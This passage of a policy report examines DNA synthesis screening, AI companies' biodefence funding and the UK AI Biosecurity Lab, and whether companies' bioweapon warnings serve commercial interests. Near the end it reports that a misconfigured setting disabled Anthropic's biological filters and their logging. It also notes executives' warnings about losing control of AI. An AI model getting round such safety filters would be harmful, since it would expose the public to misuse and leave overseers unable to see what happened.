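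Zakaria and colleagues think many providers in poorer countries don't screen because their governments have never considered the subject, not because anyone opposes screening. Among richer countries, the United Kingdom published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would require everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. For a company with annual revenue of $300 million, the maximum fine would be $15 million, 20 times the maximum in S. 3741.

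China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk, and no national requirement that they screen orders. Some of the largest Chinese providers, including BGI, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and follow its screening rules. ChinaTalk argues that screening belongs in the AI talks between Washington and Beijing because each government could adopt it without waiting for the other. A country that screens DNA orders gains some protection whatever its rival does. Limits on military AI are harder to negotiate because a country that kept to them while its rival cheated would end up weaker.

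Supporters also hope that American rules will lead foreign companies to screen more of their orders from other countries. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, by Mehta and Hopkins, made this argument for the Institute for Progress, which later helped to organise the June letter. Buyers in the United States account for some 30% to 40% of purchases worldwide, and Mehta and Hopkins think that rules for all companies selling to these buyers could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. To reach half, foreign companies would have to apply the American checks to some of their other customers too. Screening of the other half would still depend on other governments or on the sellers' own choice.

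### Who would pay, and who might gain

Screening would cost AI companies almost nothing, because DNA sellers would do the work. The sellers' costs also look modest. Two non-profit projects, SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, give away software for checking sequences. Verifying customers is more expensive, but ChinaTalk expects AI to make it cheaper.

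In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite a British estimate that every £1 spent on screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits, and they expect a similar result in the United States. An estimate like this depends heavily on the assumed probability of an attack, which requires guessing how many people have a motive to carry one out. If the true probability were a tenth of the assumed one, and the benefits fell in proportion, each £1 would return only 35p.

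The more common complaint is regulatory capture, the risk that rules end up protecting the established companies they are supposed to control. Large DNA manufacturers already have screening departments, so a new law would change little for them, while a small rival would have to build or buy a system. Mehta and Hopkins take this risk seriously. They want public standards from NIST and a competitive market in screening services, so that small sellers can hire someone to do the checks.

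Hovde and colleagues argue the opposite, that one standard for everybody prevents capture. At present a seller that skips the checks can undercut one that pays for them, and NSTM-6 acknowledged that responsible companies have had to compete on those terms. Both arguments have some force, because a law would end careless sellers' unfair advantage but would also suit the large companies whose executives signed the letter. The law's effect would depend heavily on details such as the free tools, exemptions and technical help that S. 3741 would provide.

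### Esvelt's objection and the supporters' reply

Screening has mostly worked by checking whether a sequence resembles one that scientists already know is dangerous. AI design tools make this less reliable because they may propose a sequence that does the same job as a known toxin but looks less like it. Mehta and Hopkins warn that policies based on lists may quickly become obsolete.

Judging a sequence by what it does would be better but is much harder. In 2010 the US National Academies concluded that nobody could reliably predict from a genetic sequence whether an organism would cause disease. AI may help with this too, and S. 3741 would have NIST develop models that predict a sequence's function. Such a model could also be misused, so NIST would presumably have to decide who could see it.

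Esvelt, who called present defences "woefully inadequate", supports screening but criticises how sellers practise it. He signed the June letter, and the MIT Media Lab, where he works, launched SecureDNA in 2019. That system compares orders with a list of dangerous sequences while both remain encrypted, which hides the list from sellers and customers' designs from the list's keepers. ChinaTalk supports his criticism of current practice, noting that investigators have found suppliers willing to ship fragments of dangerous pathogens with very little scrutiny.

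Supporters of screening have conceded much of this. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written the day after the White House published NSTM-6, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) welcomed the policy as a big step. But they accepted that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, and that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless their developers improve them. All three work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that has made DNA screening one of its main causes, and Alexanian had spent years building a free screening tool. They propose screening shorter sequences, securing benchtop machines and developing new software that can recognise AI-designed threats. As far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

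Sentinel Bio has set itself four targets for 2030:

- More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers.
- 90% of providers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests.
- A would-be attacker can't easily tell which companies might let an order through.
- Legitimate scientists can still get DNA cheaply and without much trouble.

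These targets are ambitious compared with what Zakaria and colleagues found, but they would still leave gaps. If there are about 700 providers, Sentinel Bio could meet its first target even if up to 140 of them failed to screen. It therefore also wants attackers to be unsure which companies those are. An attacker who had to guess would have roughly a four in five chance of having his first order screened, and if the seller reported him, police could find him before he tried another. The same uncertainty makes it hard for the public to judge screening, because officials who published the names of companies that fail their tests would also be showing attackers which ones to order from.

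Monrad and colleagues call themselves optimistic but say they would give screening a lower priority if technology made it too unreliable. They have also begun work on other checkpoints, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens, which could catch some people who don't need to order DNA.

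## What biodefence policies do AI companies ask for and pay for?

DNA screening can stop some attackers from getting their materials, but it can't help once a pathogen is spreading. AI companies have also asked for measures that would limit an outbreak, whatever caused it. In June 2025, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected coming models to reach its High threshold. In the same statement, OpenAI called for stronger DNA screening, earlier detection of new pathogens, infrastructure hardened against biological threats, and investment in new biosecurity technology.

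OpenAI covered all of these requests in one short paragraph. It linked the screening request to President Trump's executive order but didn't name a law, agency or budget for the others.

### Detection, vaccines, air and testing

In its action plan of June 2026, OpenAI said it wants to support metagenomic sequencing to detect outbreaks sooner. This method reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for. OpenAI also wants AI to help experts combine the results with data from clinics, farms and the environment.

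Google DeepMind announced a similar programme with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that improves algorithms, to make metagenomic sequencing cheaper. DeepMind is also adapting its watermarking technology so that DNA sellers could recognise AI-generated sequences. Raj Panjabi, the former White House biosecurity official, has asked for watermarks like these, but an attacker could avoid them by using a model that doesn't add any.

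Software can analyse only the samples that somebody collects, however good it is. *A New National Purpose*, from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, urged British ministers to pay for sewage monitoring at airports. A system that looks for anything unusual will also find plenty of harmless microbes, and false alarms of that kind made people lose trust in the American BioWatch programme.

OpenAI is trying to speed up vaccines and treatments by offering researchers its models and asking governments to fund testing facilities and strengthen manufacturing and delivery. Google DeepMind is giving trusted researchers its latest systems for designing vaccines, and Isomorphic Labs has set up a unit to design medicines during an outbreak.

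The companies are therefore offering help mainly with research and design, and leaving most of the slower stages to others. Suppose a vaccine takes 100 days, ten of them for design. If AI cut the design to one day, the whole process would still take 91 days. But if infections doubled every week, saving those nine days would mean almost 60% fewer infections by the time the vaccine was ready.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which works on vaccines against epidemic diseases, is using an OpenAI model to work on an Ebola strain spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The strain had no licensed vaccine in May 2026, according to *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026).

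OpenAI's request on indoor air is much vaguer. OpenAI writes in the action plan that AI may speed up the development and use of clean-air technologies and better masks, but it doesn't ask for a ventilation standard or for money to install equipment in buildings. Google DeepMind's announcement doesn't mention indoor air. This is a strange gap in plans meant to deal with unknown pathogens. Perhaps the companies say less about indoor air because an AI model can contribute more to designing a vaccine than to installing filters in schools.

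AI companies ask more firmly for government testing of models. Amodei wants compulsory tests, and Hassabis has proposed a standards body that would begin with voluntary ones. Google DeepMind also supports a federal safety framework for the most advanced models, according to AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push*. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working with the American and British testing institutes, and in 2026 it asked governments to fund testing infrastructure and provide secure places to evaluate models.

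These institutes have very different funding. The British one has £360 million from the government, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will get about $10 million in 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The British figure covers more than one year, so the gap in annual spending is smaller than it looks. The American centre has so little money that it must choose what to test. In its *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security advises it to put pandemic-level risks first.

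### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a National AI Biosecurity Initiative with £165 million of public money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) allocates £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million to better surveillance and to countermeasures against priority pathogens. The government also gave the AI Security Institute, which tests models, another £120 million.

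The lab will be an independent non-profit. It will start by trying to detect new threats earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments, which are two of the measures that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have asked for. It will work with the government's health, animal health and defence laboratories, and with the medicines regulator on how to assess drugs designed by AI.

The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes what each company will contribute:

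- OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and trusted access to its most capable relevant models.
- Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support.
- Google DeepMind's scientists will join research collaborations, and the company "will look to provide" trusted access to Gemini and specialised science models.
- Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, will provide its own models and expertise.

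Google DeepMind's contribution has no stated value, and its wording on access stops short of a promise.

The £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic is described as credits, not cash. A credit is a prepaid allowance for using a company's models or computers, so the lab can't use it to pay a virologist, buy a sequencing machine or run a clinical trial. Paul's *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics* adds the credits to the public money in its headline as if they were interchangeable.

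If the lab employed 200 people for five years, it would have £200,000 of credits and £100,000 of public money per person per year. The public money would have to cover salaries, equipment and everything else. Some projects might use that many credits, since AI agents can run for days on a hard problem, but the lab could easily run short of cash first.

Credits may also cost the companies less than their face value. If a company spent 50p running its models for every £1 it charged, £100 million of credits would cost it £50 million, or less if the lab didn't use them all. The Cabinet Office did not say how it had priced the credits, how long they would last or what the lab would pay once they ran out.

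Trusted access could matter more than the credits. Anthropic and OpenAI block much dual-use biology on their public models, so even a well-funded biodefence lab might not get answers from the best models without special access.

### Cash, credits and public budgets

OpenAI had already used a similar arrangement in Rosalind Biodefense, which it launched in May 2026. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says OpenAI will pay for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, and will help them launch their tools. It doesn't mention cash grants. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is building software that screens DNA orders by what the sequences do. SecureDNA is also using the model for screening, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Selected teams in the US and allied governments can use GPT-Rosalind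 too.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has far more money to give. Its 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It has pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", and in March it planned to spend at least $1 billion during the year. The resilience programme includes preparing for natural and AI-enabled biological threats, but also making AI models safer, especially for young people.

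The $1 billion pledged by OpenAI's nonprofit foundation was to cover medical research, jobs and community programmes as well as biodefence, and the foundation did not say in March how much would go to biodefence. The headline of Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion* links the whole sum to biological risks and the disruption AI may cause. In August, Teraz.sk's *OpenAI podporí výskum proti zneužitiu AI na výrobu biologických zbraní* (2026) reported that OpenAI would support research into preventing people from using AI to make biological weapons.

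The foundation can make large grants. In September it announced more than $125 million for scientific data, whereas in 2024 it gave away only about $7.6 million in total. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes the new grants, which are for medical research in general, though some of the data might help in an epidemic. A biodefence programme the same size as these grants would nearly match the British government's cash for the lab.

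The table compares these commitments with public spending in Britain, converting dollars at about $1.34 to the pound. That rate is implied by the figures in Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (2026), whose text misprints pounds as euros. The £1 billion figure for a National Biosecurity Centre comes from *Greater security delivered for the British people with record billion-pound investment* (2025), a press release from Defra, the environment department. AI News reports the Isomorphic Labs pledge, and Digital Watch's *UK Defence Innovation opens Biosecurity Frontiers competition with up to £2 million* describes the smallest item.

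| Commitment | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Biosecurity Centre | £1 billion | Public money for new laboratories |
| OpenAI Foundation's plans for 2026 | At least $1 billion (£750 million) | Spending on all its programmes; the share for biodefence was not announced |
| UK National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Public money, including £100 million for the lab |
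| OpenAI's contribution to the lab | £100 million | Computing and model credits |
| Anthropic's contribution to the lab | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access and technical support |
| Isomorphic Labs' pledge | $7 million (£5 million) | Money for infectious disease research in Asia |
| UK Biosecurity Frontiers competition | Up to £2 million | Public funding for five to seven projects |

At face value, the two companies' credits are worth more than the whole British initiative but a fifth as much as the new centre. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has made biosecurity grants of more than $290 million (about £216 million), slightly more than the credits.

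Credits are also less useful to laboratories that lose their other income, because a public health laboratory that has to dismiss its biologists will get little from a free model. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) found that AI companies were investing heavily in the life sciences while changes to US federal funding continued to disrupt the field.

OpenAI hopes that private investors will pay for some biodefence work. In its 2025 statement, it predicted that safety and security services would "pencil out for investors" and promised to help new companies in the field. That may work for DNA screening, which DNA sellers need all the time. But few buyers other than governments seem likely to want a pandemic detector in an ordinary year, so many of these start-ups would still depend on public budgets.

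### Why not just restrict the models?

Vaccines and clean air, like DNA screening, can protect people no matter which AI model an attacker used, or whether he used one at all. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that not all organisations would take the same precautions and that the world might soon face widely available AI that is good at biology. In March 2026, Altman said that no company could deal with AI's new threats alone and called for "a society-wide response".

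Defences such as outbreak detection are also useful even if the executives are wrong about the danger, because they could save lives in the next natural epidemic. Government money spent on filtering biology questions is wasted if nobody was going to misuse the answers. Filters also make some biologists' work harder, whereas funding for vaccines and surveillance pays for more of it.

Defensive research can create its own risks because it gives more people access to powerful dual-use tools. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) describes Google as betting that models that could create new biological risks can also help prevent them. OpenAI tries to limit these risks by vetting institutions, and its action plan excludes dangerous gain-of-function research from approved uses.

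One objection to these policies is that defences take years to build, while AI models change in months. Britain announced its National Biosecurity Centre in June 2025, but it is not due to open until the financial year 2033–34, according to Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng xây dựng trung tâm*, a Vietnamese news report. That is a wait of about eight years, and ChatGPT had been out for less than three when the centre was announced. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, says in The Star's copy of the article on the British lab that the speed of the technology compared with that of governments keeps her up at night.

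OpenAI's answer is to let defenders use powerful models before "less responsible actors" have anything similar. Epoch AI estimated in May that open-weight models are about four months behind the best ones. If that's right, defenders and other vetted users have about four months of exclusive access to a new model's full abilities. That might be long enough to find promising vaccine designs, but hardly long enough to test one in people or build a factory.

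Some defences are faster to set up than a new laboratory complex. In the year to July 2026, Britain opened a Moderna plant for making mRNA vaccines, according to the *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026). Testing can be faster still. The AI Security Institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, although a government can only learn about a danger from a test, which doesn't protect anyone from infection.

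Because defences take a long time to build, there is therefore a good argument for keeping restrictions on models in the meantime, but the delay doesn't justify putting off the defences. Governments can buy masks and air filters before anyone knows which pathogen they will face, so AI companies that want quick protection should ask for these much more clearly than they do now.

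## Does the emphasis on biology serve the companies' interests?

Many critics think AI companies warn about catastrophes, including biological weapons, because the warnings are good for business. These critics often merge three questions: whether executives believe the warnings, whether they benefit from them, and whether the warnings are true. A firm that sells burglar alarms can profit from saying that burglary is rising whether or not it believes this, and the claim could be true or false in either case.

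The British politician Darren Jones tried to set motive aside in September 2026. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he described a debate that ranged from fears of the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype", and wrote that governments had to step in "either way". That goes a bit too far, since governments would have much less to do if the danger were hype, but a company can profit from a warning without having made it up.

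### Advertising the product

When a company warns that its product is dangerous, it also implies that the product is powerful. Critics made this point more often in June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares on a stock exchange for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). On 1 June, two days before the joint letter on biological weapons came out, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted draft IPO papers to the US regulator. Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising AI hype, called the companies' talk of a possible slowdown "pre-IPO marketing", according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026).

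Marcus was talking about slowing AI development, not about biology. The timing of the biology warnings is weak evidence, because Amodei had given the Senate much the same warning almost three years earlier. Google, Microsoft and Meta had also been publicly traded for years when their AI chiefs signed the letter.

Anthropic's prospectus is a better test because the company wrote it for investors. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, or about 28% (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). SpaceX's filing had 38 pages of risks out of more than 250, or about 15%. But companies have to disclose their risks, and Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, said long lists are common (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

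Anthropic's IPO filing mentioned the design of biological weapons alongside cyberattacks as examples of misuse, in a sentence quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, but biology was not its main focus. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to sound normal. If the warning about biology were mainly an advertisement to investors, Anthropic would presumably have emphasised it more in the filing.

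Anthropic advertised its caution. Its founders presented the share sale as a step towards reducing AI's risks, and the company wrote that the market would reward trustworthy systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. A reputation for safety is worth more when customers believe in the danger, so the warnings may well help sales. Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares in November, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The warnings didn't frighten investors off, but we can't tell whether they attracted any.

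### Blaming outsiders

In Amodei's main example, the danger comes from a disturbed loner, not from the company or its race with rivals. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the focus on CBRN weapons has drawn attention away from how armed forces already use AI, such as for surveillance and choosing targets. They cite three Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which they say contributed to many civilian deaths in Gaza. None of these is a chatbot or built on one, but Khlaaf and colleagues fear that armed forces will use commercial models in similar ways.

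Critics who say it does have their best evidence in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if they had trained it mainly on biological sequences. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, which suggests how much concern about biology influenced the rules. Almost no existing model reached the general threshold, so the requirement did not cover military uses of current models.

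Khlaaf and colleagues think it may be necessary to remove personal data from training material and to keep military AI separate from commercial models. Either measure would probably cost an AI company far more than a biology filter, so the emphasis on CBRN weapons is convenient for the companies. The researchers leave open whether anyone neglected military uses on purpose.

The emphasis on biology also leaves out dangers that come from the companies' own plans and don't require a terrorist. TheZvi describes Anthropic's core business plan as using its models to build better ones, which the company says it must do to keep up with rivals. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

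However, Altman and Amodei both warned the UN Security Council about losing control of AI. A warning about misuse also draws attention to whoever supplied the model. After Anthropic published its five cases, Representative Greg Casar said that relying on the company to stop its own users showed the urgent need for regulation, Common Dreams reported.

### Protecting closed models

Anthropic sells access to models that it keeps on its own computers, and an open-weight model of similar quality would threaten that income. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) calls open-weight AI the company's "worst nightmare" and accuses it of casting suspicion on such models. The Star reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have also accused Anthropic of seeking regulation to sideline competitors.

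Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) describes how people were already using biological weapons as an argument against open models. That year the anonymous blogger 1a3orn made a more careful version of the criticism in *Propaganda or Science*. 1a3orn checked the sources on biological risk in a Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper about releasing highly capable models, and argued that researchers must show two things to justify restrictions: that chatbots give uplift, and that a lack of knowledge is a significant obstacle to making a weapon.

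None of the sources met that standard. The best was Anthropic's account of its unpublished findings, and the rest ultimately relied on a single experiment with no control group.

In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, a SecureBio employee agreed that none of the papers showed that 2023 models increased the risk. But the policy paper had said in a footnote that it was not claiming this, and it was concerned with later models. The employee added that biosecurity researchers withhold some evidence because it could help an attacker. 1a3orn replied that an organisation that wants laws passed because of secret information needs to be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence and funding. Trials since then have had comparison groups, but they have not shown that lack of information is a novice's main obstacle.

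Commercial self-interest explains Anthropic's position on open models better than it explains the other companies' positions. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI backed the July letter in favour of open-weight models, though their leaders had signed the June letter on biology.

The danger could also be real even if Anthropic profits from pointing it out. The online essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help would kill around 100,000 people a year on average. An extra one in 1,000 chance each year of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, which the essay says killed 30 million people, would account for 30,000 of those deaths, so the author must be assuming a higher chance or deadlier pandemics. The author admits that the estimate depends heavily on how many competent bioterrorists there are. Anthropic would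 benefit from keeping such models off the market whether the estimate is right or far too high.

### Leaving other industries to pay

The June letter's signatories wanted a law that would cost DNA sellers money and AI companies almost nothing. AI companies seem to be trying to gain a reputation for responsibility while another industry pays to reduce a danger that AI companies are increasing.

Mehta and Hopkins, though, list DNA manufacturers' own support among the reasons that compulsory screening gained political momentum. Amodei has also asked for compulsory tests that could keep Anthropic's own models off the market.

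A fairer complaint is that AI companies haven't offered to share the cost of the checks. If their models add to the risk, they should arguably help small DNA sellers pay for them. OpenAI gives some developers of screening tools free use of a model, which helps but doesn't pay for staff to verify customers.

### Appealing to both parties

AI executives who want a hearing from both parties have a reason to talk about biological weapons, because Republicans and Democrats can both treat them as a matter of national security. In November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris, a Democrat, warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons", as Semafor reported. Two months earlier the Republican senator Mitt Romney had heard testimony about AI and biosecurity from witnesses including Jeff Alstott of RAND. Romney said it "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed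 network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

Mehta and Hopkins call this agreement between the parties rare and say it is helping DNA screening gain momentum. The agreement doesn't cover everything the executives want. President Trump called their September warnings about AI "a hoax".

Presenting AI mainly as a security problem could also do harm. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards will make national security failures worse, because the threats and hazards interact. For instance, an army that adopts an unreliable commercial model also gives its enemies new ways to attack.

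### A community that already worried about pandemics

Amodei's concern about biology may come more from the people around him than from an interest in sales. Many early staff, advisers and funders of AI companies had ties to effective altruism, a movement that promotes data-driven philanthropy and pays special attention to threats to human survival. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a leading funder close to the movement, already treated AI and biosecurity as related priorities. Its *Technology Policy Fellowship* invited applications for a policy fellowship covering "especially AI and biotechnology". The funder announced 15 fellows in the first class, all working on AI or biosecurity policy.

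Politico documented how closely the funder, the companies and Washington were connected by October 2023:

- Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million to study biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could decide how to spend both grants, and he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust that September.
- Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI policy work, sat on Anthropic's board.
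- Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been Dario Amodei's roommate.
- Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
- Fellows whose salaries it funded worked on AI or biosecurity for two Democratic and two Republican senators. One of the Democrats was Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the July hearing.

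Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico she feared that this network would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and towards licences that favoured large companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that Congress has a short attention span, so a focus on distant risks could use up its one chance to act. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other harms at the same time. Senators at the July hearing asked about present harms as well as biology.

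Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that money motivated the organisation, its funders or the people it supported. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. That removes much of the personal financial motive, but a philanthropist can still be biased towards a company whose mission he shares.

Open Philanthropy's funding didn't always lead to alarming conclusions. Smith, commenting on 1a3orn's essay, pointed to research it had funded which argued that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk. RAND had also received Open Philanthropy grants before it published the 2024 trial in which chatbots made little difference to attack plans. Another commenter, who worked at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, recalled only one occasion when the funder had suggested a project. Shared funding may still have influenced which questions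 researchers asked, because people already worried about pandemics were more likely to apply for it.

People in this network also do not always support one another. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in 2022, and the following year the centre organised the statement on extinction that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed. In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the centre published a statement saying that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" (Mint, *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*). *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners and Beff Jezos, who wants AI to advance faster.

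Amodei talks about biology much more than Altman does. The commercial explanations don't account for this difference, because OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to sell shares and both want customers. The community explanation does, because Anthropic had closer personal ties to this network. That shared background makes it more likely that Amodei means what he says, though people in a close community can also share a mistaken belief.

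### What have the companies given up?

A company gives up little by talking about a risk, so actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence that it is sincere. The table includes a commercial reason for each action because the company may also expect to profit from it.

| Action | Cost to the company | Possible commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking biology questions and banning users | Annoyed customers, and the expense of running classifiers | Fewer lawsuits and a reputation for safety |
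| Limiting the release of Claude Mythos Preview | Lost sales to the public | Publicity, and an exclusive product for large customers |
| Asking for compulsory tests | Government could delay or block the company's own models | Smaller rivals may find the tests harder to afford |
| Publishing failures of its own safeguards | Embarrassment and possible legal trouble | Very little, beyond seeming honest |

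The limited release is poor evidence about biology because hacking was the main concern. Entrepreneur reports that Anthropic gave about 40 companies access, and that critics including Sacks accused it of "regulatory capture", which the magazine describes as using warnings for marketing. Regulatory capture is different from marketing because it means getting rules that hold back competitors, not winning customers.

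The companies' support for binding rules is also mixed evidence. In 2023 Altman urged Congress to require licences for AI companies, which critics thought would protect OpenAI. Anthropic's Clark opposed licences that June because the idea "looks like picking winners", even though they might have helped his company. But the Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic later tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate.

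Anthropic's disclosure about its contractors is the hardest of these actions to explain as marketing. The Next Web reports that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the biological filters and the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic added that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. It searched the affected chats and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Its own teams had written 757 of them, and 378 came from safety tests. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

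Anthropic's formal risk ratings are also less alarming than an advertiser would want. According to Webull, the company was acting in August as though its models could significantly help people make known biological weapons, but it still rated the risk as low.

This behaviour suggests that Anthropic's concern is at least partly sincere. The costs are real but modest for a company with $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic has been relaxing its biology filters as they improve. There is less evidence about Altman and Hassabis, though both their companies have taken precautions with their models. OpenAI's precautionary rating of ChatGPT agent led to headlines such as Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), which is publicity few companies would choose.

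Sincerity matters most when outsiders can't check a claim. Anyone can read the results of a published laboratory trial without trusting Amodei. His 2023 findings and Anthropic's five cases require more trust, because the company withheld most of the evidence and had an interest in how people interpreted it. 1a3orn suggested inviting trusted critics to work on such research and paying them. Critics who could examine the evidence in confidence could judge the danger without first determining the company's motives.
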